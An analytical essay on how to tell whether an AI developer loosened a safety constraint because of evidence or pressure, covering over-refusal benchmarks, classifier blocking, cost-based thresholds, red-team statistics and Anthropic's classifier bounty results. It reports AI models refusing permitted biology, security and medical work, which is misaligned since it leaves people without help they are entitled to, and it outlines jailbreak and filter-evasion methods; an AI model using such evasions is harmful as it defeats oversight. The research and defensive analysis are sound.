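# Evidence or pressure: how to tell why an AI developer loosened a safety constraint

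## What is loosened, what excess restriction costs, and why the motive is disputed

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit both what the models will do and what the companies themselves will do with them. For example, a chatbot refuses to help someone poison a neighbour, and a company promises not to release a model above some level of danger until certain protections are in place. Any such limit is a *constraint*, and any change that makes one less strict is a *relaxation*, whatever the reason.

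A model that refuses harmless requests doesn't help the student or programmer who sent them, so a developer may have good reason to loosen its restrictions. But loosening them also tends to bring the company customers or speed, whether or not the restrictions were doing any good. People therefore argue about the motive, and an outsider who sees only the new setting and perhaps a blog post can't easily tell whether the developer learned something or gave in to pressure.

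### Five kinds of constraint

*Trained refusals* are part of the model itself. During training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to decline similar requests. The constraint loosens when, for example, a new version explains how to kill a Python process, which is an ordinary programming task, where the old version refused because the request contained the word "kill".

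A *classifier* is a smaller automated system, separate from the model, that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A developer might narrow one so that it no longer blocks a pupil's question about how snake venom works.

*Access rules* determine who may use which capability. A company loosens them when, for example, it lets any hospital's IT staff use a security tool that it had reserved for a few partners.

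*Written commitments* are published promises about the company's own conduct. A company that had promised outside testing before every release might rewrite the promise to cover only its largest models.

A *pause* is a stop to training, testing or release. A company loosens this constraint by ending the pause, for example by restarting a training run it halted after a security scare.

Most of the measured evidence on excess restriction is about refusals, because anyone with an account can count the requests that trained refusals and classifiers block. Outsiders have nothing comparable to count when a developer rewrites a promise or lifts a pause.

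### Two explanations for a relaxation

In an *evidence-driven recalibration*, a developer loosens a safety constraint because new evidence shows that it was stricter than the risk required. A *pressure-driven relaxation* is a loosening that the developer would not have made, or not at that time, without competitive, commercial or political pressure.

A change can be both a recalibration and pressure-driven, because the first depends on what the evidence showed and whether the developer acted on it, while the second depends on what the company would have done in a calmer market. Both definitions fit, for example, if a company reads its logs only because customers have started leaving for a rival, finds that a filter blocks thousands of harmless chemistry questions, and loosens the filter. Such cases are probably common, since a low rate of needless refusals is itself a selling point. *RefusalBench*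 (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models handle biology requests, observes that the leading developers openly compete on this rate.

In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* explained the loosening as a response to pressure, much as critics do. A week earlier, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Under the new wording, the company is no longer bound to delay once it stops believing it has a significant lead. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute and a long-standing critic of unregulated AI, said that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives".

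Tegmark may well be right about the incentives, but they apply to every relaxation a company makes, including the sound ones. His argument therefore justifies general suspicion but doesn't help identify the bad cases. Some incentives also favour strictness. Axios reported that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, that the Defense Department had responded by cutting its use of Claude, and that Claude then surged to the top of Apple's App Store charts. Within a few weeks, Anthropic had loosened a written commitment and kept a limit on use, both under heavy pressure, and keeping the limit seems to have won it customers.

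A developer's motive for loosening a constraint also doesn't show whether the change was justified. A company that stops blocking questions about household bleach because a rival mocked it has given way to pressure, but the change may still be right. A safety team can study a filter for months, conclude in good faith that it is too strict, and misjudge how easily attackers will exploit the looser version. Both sides first need some idea of how much harm the old restriction did.

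### How researchers measure over-refusal

*Over-refusal*, or false refusal, means refusing or blocking a harmless request. For example, in *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a standard set of safety examples and then asked it how to blow up a balloon. The model apologised and said it could not explain anything that might cause harm or damage.

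To measure over-refusal, researchers usually collect harmless prompts that sound dangerous, send each one to a model, and label each reply as an answer or a refusal. The share of refusals is the over-refusal rate.

Measured refusal rates depend on how replies are labelled. Many studies identify refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this method with the verdicts of two other language models acting as judges, over 7,664 prompts that ranged from harmless to harmful. Phrase-matching gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with an apology and then answers. It undercounted refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model refuses in a conversational tone.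 The rate also depends on which replies are counted. Kim and Kim count partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures, which yields a higher rate than counting flat refusals alone.

Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the first test suite built for the purpose, in 2023. It has 250 hand-written safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 "seemingly toxic" prompts in ten categories, produced using language models. According to Weidener and colleagues, Cui's team tested 32 models and found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

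Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for that pattern. When a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful prompt x, the chance that the model refuses some other prompt x′ also changes, roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how far the two prompts pull the model's parameters in the same direction. Lu and colleagues tracked K during safety training and found that it stayed high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. The model treated the two much alike, so training it to refuse the harmful prompts also made it refuse lookalikes. In their runs on two small open models, mixing 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals into 20,000 ordinary examples was enough to make the models refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of the harmless lookalikes.

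A developer who trains a model to refuse less should expect both fewer false refusals and more missed harms (harmful requests that get through). A developer can also cut false refusals by making the model better at telling safe prompts from harmful ones. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of why a request is harmful, without the stock refusal sentence. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that it answered rose from 39% to 71%. It still complied with only 2% of one set of harmful prompts, but its compliance on another set rose from 2% to 6%. The method therefore still had a downside, but the tradeoff is far better than that of reducing refusals across the board. Small models like this one may not behave like commercial products, however. A developer could announce a fall in false refusals after using either method, and only a test on harmful prompts shows which one it used.

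Older tests find almost no excessive refusal in current commercial models. Jordan tested six models in August 2026, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They still refuse many harmless prompts in newer test sets, including between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, refused 1.6% of the XSTest prompts and 45.2% of the FalseReject prompts. A developer could therefore cite a respectable benchmark to argue either that its model is too strict or that it is not.

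### One refusal rate, two layers

The figures above include only refusals that the model wrote. In many products, the developer also runs a classifier that can block a request before the model writes anything, which also looks like a refusal to the user.

Jordan's paper separates blocks by Anthropic's classifier from refusals by the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult subset of OR-Bench with 1,319 prompts, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. A benchmark table would report the sum, 23.6%, as the model's over-refusal rate, even though the classifier accounts for 73.7% of it.

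Opus 5 had the lowest rate of written refusals of the six models on this test, just below Google's Gemini 3 Flash (7.0%). When blocks are also counted, it becomes the third most restrictive, after Haiku 4.5 (32.8%) and GPT-5 mini (25.9%). The other developers' filters blocked so few prompts in the whole experiment that this order would hold even if all of those prompts had come from OR-Bench-Hard.

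The distinction between the model and its classifier matters when judging a relaxation. A developer can truthfully announce that its new model refuses less while a stricter classifier in front of it stops more of its users. A developer can also narrow a classifier so that it blocks less, without retraining or renaming the model, and an outsider who compares model versions would miss the change or attribute it to the wrong cause. Jordan could tell the layers apart because the API returns a code that shows why a reply stopped, but a researcher who records only whether an answer arrived cannot.

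The classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts its builders labelled harmless, and 16.3% of StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts. It blocked 34.6% of HarmBench, a second harmful set. The similar rates on the first two sets are only limited evidence that the classifier discriminated poorly. Anthropic may have aimed it at a narrower range of dangers than StrongREJECT covers, and the model itself refused another 80.8% of that set, so few of those prompts got an answer. A developer could also reasonably dispute whether some of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts are harmless.

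### What biologists lose

The most detailed evidence of harm from excess restriction comes from biology, where harmless and dangerous work use the same vocabulary. *BioTIER* (2026), a biology benchmark, describes how developers have had to choose between refusing broad categories of biological content and permitting more at the risk of letting through the content that matters most for misuse.

Weidener and colleagues built their test to isolate that choice. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within a set, only the target changes, from an ordinary human protein (benign), to a protein from a serious pathogen (borderline), to one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism (dual-use, meaning useful for research and for harm). They put every request to each of 19 models five times. They also ran a control of 15 requests that any properly adjusted model should refuse. They measured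 discrimination with Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones. J is 1 when a model separates the two perfectly and 0 when it refuses both equally often.

| Model (developer) | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | J | Control requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
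| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | under 0.01 | 1.3% |

The two Claude rows come closest in this literature to demonstrating excess restriction. Refusals of benign requests more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100% and could not rise. The newer version refused 23 prompts that the older one had answered, and 21 of them were benign. Even if Anthropic reversed that change purely to win back biology customers, the reversal would lose no safety benefit that this benchmark can detect.

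J calls for caution, though, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as a success, but these requests have a legitimate research purpose and a developer may sensibly choose to answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused nearly all of the control requests but answered most of the dual-use ones, which gave it a low J. The authors also have a stake in looser filters, since they work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write that they had run into such refusals on routine tasks before they measured them. The code and all prompts except the control requests are public, so the result is easier to check than most.

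In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested longer tasks of the sort a working biologist might give an AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. In one, which resembles work on antivenom, the agent has to come up with small proteins that bind a cobra toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the refusal rate on these tasks ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, as they did for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of the Routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. These researchers also come largely from biotechnology companies, and they say that Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a refusal reflects a strict setting but is not necessarily an error.

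Refusals are more disruptive when a model works as an agent. A person chatting with a model can rephrase a refused request and carry on, but in an automated chain a refusal at any step can end the whole task. If a model refused 5% of steps at random, it would finish a ten-step job only about 60% of the time. Real refusals cluster on certain words and topics, so the same jobs would fail every time while the rest finished.

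### Security staff, clinicians and everyone else

Security staff who defend computer networks have the same vocabulary problem as biologists. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing a machine's weak points before someone uses them. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of those in which students did not, perhaps because attackers make the same claim.

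Those models date from 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about today's products. Campbell and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, also count vague or evasive help as refusal, which raises the rate. The finding about permission may remain true longer than the percentages, because a typed claim of authority gives a model very little evidence that the claim is true.

Studies conflict on how much refusals affect clinicians. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) covers 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models tested refused none. *HealMed* (2026) found explicit refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers to medical questions across nine languages. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*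 (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of exam-style medical questions and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases, while the three comparison models refused almost none. Refusals are therefore concentrated in particular products and topics, where they are frequent, rather than spread across medical use. All three papers rely on benchmark material, which only roughly represents a clinician's work with a patient.

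Models seem to handle everyday requests better, judging by XSTest, where they now answer nearly all of the prompts. But an average can hide differences in who gets the remaining refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested this with *persona prompts*, which ask a model to respond as a certain kind of person would. They gave 16 small and medium-sized open models three harmless classification tasks with 15 personas, asking, for instance, how a Black person or a Christian person would rate the offensiveness of a text. Averaged across models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for the Black persona, 12.34% for the white persona, 8.43% for the transgender woman persona and 4.32% for the man persona.

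The study shows that a filter or a training method can make more errors on prompts that mention certain groups. It does not show that Black users meet more refusals, because the persona was a phrase in the prompt and not the identity of the person typing. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Newer models mostly refused less. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87.36% of prompts and the later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.10%. Google's Gemma models were an exception and refused more in the newer generation. Refusal rates can also differ by language. *HealMed* recorded no refusals from GPT-4o on medical questions in English and 2.00% in Zulu.

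The measured harms of over-refusal are all counts of unanswered requests, but researchers also raise broader concerns. Kim and Kim write that false refusals diminish users' trust, and Wintermute and colleagues cite concerns that they disrupt legitimate research. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals give attackers an advantage, because attackers can switch to models without safeguards while defenders at respectable firms cannot. These harms are plausible, but a refusal count does not measure lost trust, delayed experiments or breached networks. Until someone measures them, a developer who cites them to justify loosening a constraint is relying on complaints and arguments.

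### A cost is not a clearance

Even a perfect measurement of over-refusal would show only that a constraint blocks legitimate requests, not that loosening it is safe. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4% of the benign biology requests, which on an over-refusal test alone would place it among the best models in Weidener and colleagues' panel. But it also refused just one of 75 attempts at the control requests, which every model should refuse.

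Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 "Red-Team" tasks, each with a biological hazard hidden in an attached data file. Refusal rates for these tasks ranged from 1% to 62%, and most combinations of model and software refused them less often than the Routine tasks. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the systems tested, which suggests that the filters react to the wording of a request and not to the biology in it. If so, narrowing such a filter would unblock a good deal of legitimate research, but it would also let through some of the hazards that the filter had been catching more or less by accident.

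The missed hazards are an argument for loosening the filter only if most dangerous users know how to disguise a request, in which case the filter provides little protection. If most of them type the alarming word instead, the crude filter may be stopping the people it should. Neither benchmark can show which is true, because that depends on who sends the requests and what they could do with a reply.

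## A model of when loosening is justified

How strict a filter should be depends on how likely each request is to be harmful and how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to block a harmless one. Refusal benchmarks don't measure either one. A short calculation shows how the two combine and which changes in either would justify loosening the filter.

### The blocking rule

The calculation comes from cost-sensitive classification, which studies how to sort cases into two classes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle that a system should choose the action with the lower expected cost.

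Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, b the cost of blocking a harmless request, and m the cost of a missed harm. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only when the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)b. Allowing the request is a mistake only when it is harmful, so its expected cost is pm. The filter should therefore block when

pm > (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p > b/(b + m).

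Neither m nor b has to be measured in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives. Only the ratio of m to b affects the threshold, so a developer who can't put a number on either one can still ask how many blocked students would be as bad as one missed harm.

Suppose b = 1 and m = 9,999. The threshold is then 1/10,000, or 0.0001. A request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful is almost certainly innocent, but the filter should still block it. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

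Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it chooses to block the *safety margin*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger margin against cyberattacks than it gave any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. A screenshot of a harmless request that Fable 5 blocked is evidence of a false positive, but it doesn't show that the margin is too large.

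If b doubles to 2, the threshold becomes 2/10,001, or just under 0.0002. When m is much larger than b, the threshold is close to b/m, so doubling b roughly doubles the level of risk the filter lets through.

### How competition gets into the formula

The rule doesn't specify which losses to include in b. Suppose b = 1 covers only the time a user loses when the filter blocks a harmless request. A rival then releases a model that answers the same requests, and the company expects each false positive to cost it an equal amount in cancelled subscriptions. If the company adds that loss to b, the threshold doubles, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

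Companies routinely set thresholds this way in other fields. The documentation of scikit-learn, a software library for machine learning, includes an example that picks the cut-off for bank loans by minimising a "business cost". Anthropic does something similar in its published guidance on how Claude should weigh requests. It counts indirect benefits to the company among the reasons to help, and damage to the company's reputation among the costs of being unhelpful. It also counts legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic among the costs of a harmful answer, so the company's interests can raise m as well as b. (The guidance is about Claude's own judgement, and doesn't set classifier thresholds.)

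Lost revenue is some evidence of what users lose, because people cancel when the blocked requests mattered to them. But a developer who adds lost revenue to an estimate that already includes users' losses counts part of the harm twice. And a customer who gets the answer from a rival may lose very little, even though the company loses a sale. One way to separate the company's losses from users' losses is to set the company's to zero and recompute the threshold. If the looser setting is still correct, the relaxation is justified no matter how much the company wanted the money.

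Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, a mistake that is easy to make here. A developer might argue that m is low because attackers can get the same answer from another company's model. That can be a good argument, but harmless users can often get the answer there too, which lowers b. If m and b both fall by half, the threshold doesn't change.

### What can legitimately move the setting

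A better classifier can justify fewer blocks even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose a filter blocks any question with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being harmful. If the old classifier puts a question about a blood test at one in a thousand and a more accurate one puts it at one in a million, switching to the new classifier unblocks the question.

The developer may also learn that it overestimated the harm. If tests show that the model gives attackers much less help than the developer feared, and m falls from 9,999 to 999, the threshold rises to 0.001. Or the developer may learn that harmful requests are rarer than it assumed, which lowers p. Elkan derives how p should change with the share of harmful cases. If a classifier trained on a half-harmful set of examples gives a request a probability of 0.5, but only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the correct probability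 for that request is 0.0001. This correction assumes that harmful requests are less common in real use than in training but otherwise look the same, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs look different.

New safeguards elsewhere can reduce the expected harm from each miss. If account monitoring stops nine in ten of the attacks that get past a filter, that harm falls to a tenth and the threshold rises about tenfold. But the monitoring has to work on attacks the filter misses. A monitor that looks for the same alarming words will mostly catch what the filter has already blocked.

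A constraint may also add no protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several protections, including an added instruction that primes a model to refuse. The instruction blocked nothing harmful, but the model refused 39% of 100 harmless prompts with it, compared with 8% with no protections. On that evidence, a developer could remove the instruction without losing protection against the attacks tested.

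Finally, the developer may have misjudged b. It might discover that many of the people it blocks are nurses checking a dose. It might also find that b is lower than it thought, because b depends on what happens after a block. With a *fallback*, the system sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so the user loses only the difference between the two answers. A fallback therefore justifies a stricter filter than an outright refusal would. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. In the formula, m was very large and the fallback kept b down.

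A rival's product launch is not in itself any of these findings.

### The trade-off curve

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer picks the score at which blocking starts. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A language model labels a request "safe" or "unsafe", and the software converts the relative weight the model gives the two words into a probability that the request is unsafe. The operator sets the threshold for blocking. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more missed harms. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives a curve.

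As with trained refusals, a developer can cut false positives by moving along this curve or by building a classifier with a better curve. To tell which it did, an outsider needs both error rates at the old and new settings. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports both rates for a filter called Jev, as the share of 720 harmful prompts that received an answer and the share of 250 harmless prompts that did not. The paper describes its best thresholds as exploratory because they were chosen on the same prompts used for the evaluation. A threshold tuned this way will usually score better on those prompts than on new requests.

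Many papers instead summarise the whole curve in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. A filter can fail even when its AUROC is high. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied filters that screen out planted false documents before a chatbot reads them. When they padded the planted documents to a normal length with scrambled words, their own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at the threshold in use, up from zero. Resetting the threshold to block 5% of clean documents lowered the miss rate to 32.1%. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences, and 12 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

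### Two filters with the same headline

A count of blocked requests doesn't show how many of them were harmful, as an invented example illustrates. A company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its old filter blocks 40% of the harmless requests and 99 of the harmful ones. The company is considering two replacements, A and B. Each blocks 6% of the harmless requests, but A blocks 99 of the harmful ones and B blocks 90.

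| | Old filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 399,960 | 59,994 | 59,994 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Total blocks | 400,059 | 60,093 | 60,084 |
| Fall in total blocks | – | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Missed harms | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total cost if b = 1 and m = 9,999 | 409,959 | 69,993 | 159,984 |

With either filter, the company could announce an 85% reduction in blocks, about the same as Anthropic reported for Fable 5's biology fallbacks in August 2026. Users would notice no difference between A and B, because their totals differ by only nine blocks per million requests. Harmful requests are so rare that a filter's performance on them barely affects the total.

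Filter A is better than the old filter at any value of m, but whether B is better depends on m. Compared with the old filter, B blocks 339,966 fewer harmless requests and misses nine more harmful ones, which is 37,774 fewer harmless requests blocked for each extra miss. At m = 9,999, B is better and does less than half as much total harm as the old filter. If a single miss could help someone cause an epidemic, m is far above 37,774 and the company should keep the old filter until it can build A. Readers therefore can't judge the change if a developer announces the 85% figure without a miss rate and some estimate of m.

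### What a clean test can show

The miss rate is hard to measure because real harmful requests are rare and often disguised. Developers therefore write or collect harmful prompts and count how many get through. If the true miss rate is q and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all n prompts is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300, that is about 4.9%. A filter with a miss rate of 1% or more would therefore catch all 300 prompts less than 5% of the time, so if none get through, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

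The general version is the *rule of three*: if n tests produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. In the example above, 30 tests without a failure would be about enough to rule out a filter that misses 10%, as B does. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 such tests, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

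To justify a relaxation, a developer often needs to show that the new filter is no worse than the old one, which takes more data than bounding a single rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per version. She also bases the required strength of a clean result on how bad each kind of error would be, much as the blocking rule does for a single request. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be acceptable as dangerous, a clean result must be 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. That takes 915 prompts if the harm rates are 0.5% and 1%, and 9,204 if they are a tenth as high.

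All of this assumes independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states in its account of the rule. Adversarial testing, in which people try to break the safeguard, violates both conditions. A tester who fails with one wording learns from the failure and tries another, so the attempts depend on one another and the chance of success changes as the tester improves. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts by one expert as a single trial. One clean trial rules out only miss rates above 95%. The probability also changes after release, because once somebody finds a wording that works, others can copy it.

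Prompts from a common template cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a developer's 300 prompts consist of 25 variants of each of 12 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Under the standard correction, which Kaur applies as an approximation, the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The limit on the miss rate is then about 3.4% instead of 1%.

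Adversarial testing can still be very informative, but its value depends on how much more often it breaks dangerous systems than acceptable ones, not on the number of attempts. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break a dangerous system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. The campaign is nine times as likely to fail if the system is acceptable (90% against 10%). If a campaign would break both kinds 90% of the time, its failure gives the developer no evidence about which kind the system is, however skilled the testers are.

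### Motive as an inference

The same reasoning applies to a company's motive. An observation helps distinguish two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more likely it is. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Evidence and pressure can both contribute to a decision to loosen a constraint, so the calculation needs two explanations that exclude each other. Either the developer would have made the change at that time on the evidence alone, or it would not have made the change then without pressure. Suppose a company loosens a filter and an outsider initially considers the two explanations equally likely. The percentages below are invented.

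| Observation | Chance if the evidence was enough | Chance if pressure was needed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company cites user complaints | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| A rival released a looser product the week before | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| The company publishes miss rates for both filters | 60% | 20% | 3 |

The complaints don't change the odds, because a strict filter produces complaints whatever the company's reasons for loosening it. The rival's release makes pressure a more likely explanation, but the published miss rates more than offset this. The ratios multiply to 1.2, which means a 55% chance that the evidence was enough. If the company had not published its miss rates, the last ratio would be 40% over 80%, or 0.5, and the chance would be about 17%. Not publishing counts as evidence because the outsider expects a company with good results to publish them more often than not.

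Nobody knows the real percentages, and multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent under each explanation. The method still helps locate a disagreement. A critic might say that, if the evidence was enough, the chance of the rival's timing was 5% rather than 20%. That lowers the final figure from 55% to 23%, and the two sides can then argue about how often rivals release looser products. Max Tegmark's claim that AI companies give in to incentives belongs in the starting odds.

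### Why criteria fixed in advance count for more

A company under pressure can write the same blog post as a company that has learned something. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. An easily faked signal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it provides little evidence about which kind of company sent it.

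A signal can be harder to fake when the sender has something to lose. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined *costly signals* in 2023 as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to follow through. One type, tying hands, is a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Others involve spending money at the outset, for example on testing facilities, or accepting continuing costs such as regular verification.

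A developer commits itself when it announces, before running a test, the result that would justify loosening a filter. If the new filter then fails the test, the developer must either keep the strict setting or publicly break its word. Suppose that a company under pressure will loosen the filter whatever the result, and that its new filter has a 50% chance of passing. A company that acts only on evidence will loosen the filter only if the new one passes. Among companies that loosen their filters, a passed test is therefore twice as likely for one acting on evidence as for one acting under pressure.

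Suppose the company announces nothing, runs five separate tests, each with a 50% chance of a favourable result, and afterwards cites whichever looks best. It has a 97% chance of getting at least one favourable result (1 − 0.5⁵). The ratio falls to about 1.03, so a favourable figure chosen afterwards is almost no evidence of motive, even when it is accurate. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria before testing for much the same reason. The argument also applies to resumption conditions, which must be met before a paused activity may restart.

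An advance commitment is only as strong as the consequences of breaking it, and CSET cautions that companies may see those consequences differently from governments. If nobody checks the result, the consequences are small. Companies also have an incentive to choose easy criteria once outsiders start giving them credit for having criteria. Both A and B would pass if the promise were to loosen the filter only if total blocks fall by 80%, even though that sounds strict. A promise to loosen it only if the new filter misses at most 6 of 300 independent harmful prompts would separate them, because A would pass about 97% of the time and B almost never.

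## Controlled tests of a loosened safeguard

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published methods that they say cut over-refusal without letting more harm through. Three company papers from 2025 and 2026 report at least some of the before-and-after error rates needed to check that claim. Anthropic published much less when it tightened and then loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5, a commercial model, in the summer of 2026.

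### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds filters from a written list of rules called a constitution. The rules name categories of forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry. A language model with no safety training writes example requests and answers for each category, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. The team trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. A developer can loosen such a filter by adding permitted categories and retraining it.

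The first version was so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws. They looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent in 113 reports, but none described a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave.

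Few customers would accept a product that refuses 44% of requests, so the team built a second version, limited to chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, the increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable on chemistry questions than across all the conversations. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The team had picked thresholds that caught as many of its jailbreak prompts as possible within fixed limits on false positives, so 4.4% may be somewhat optimistic.

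The paper's summary includes both the thousands of hours of attacks and the 0.38% figure, but they describe different systems. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a third filter, which the team built with the new method and the first version's weapons rules. It refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with 44% for the first version, and a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded less often against it. But the attackers had written those prompts to beat the first version, and none of them had tried to break the new filter. People adapt their prompts to the filter they are attacking, so replaying old attacks tends to make a new filter look stronger than it is. Sharma and colleagues give a similar caveat.

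New attackers did break a filter of this kind in February 2025, when Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week and challenged participants to get the model to answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't know. It also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas it could have patched the holes in a real product. Both points are fair, but the 4.4% miss rate on fixed prompts still gave little idea of how long the filter would hold out against people who could learn from their failures.

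### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next design. Attackers had beaten the older filters by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or by having the model disguise its answer, so the new classifier reads each answer together with the question. To save money, the system screens every exchange with a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier.

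The team compared four systems using the same basic bounty method. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

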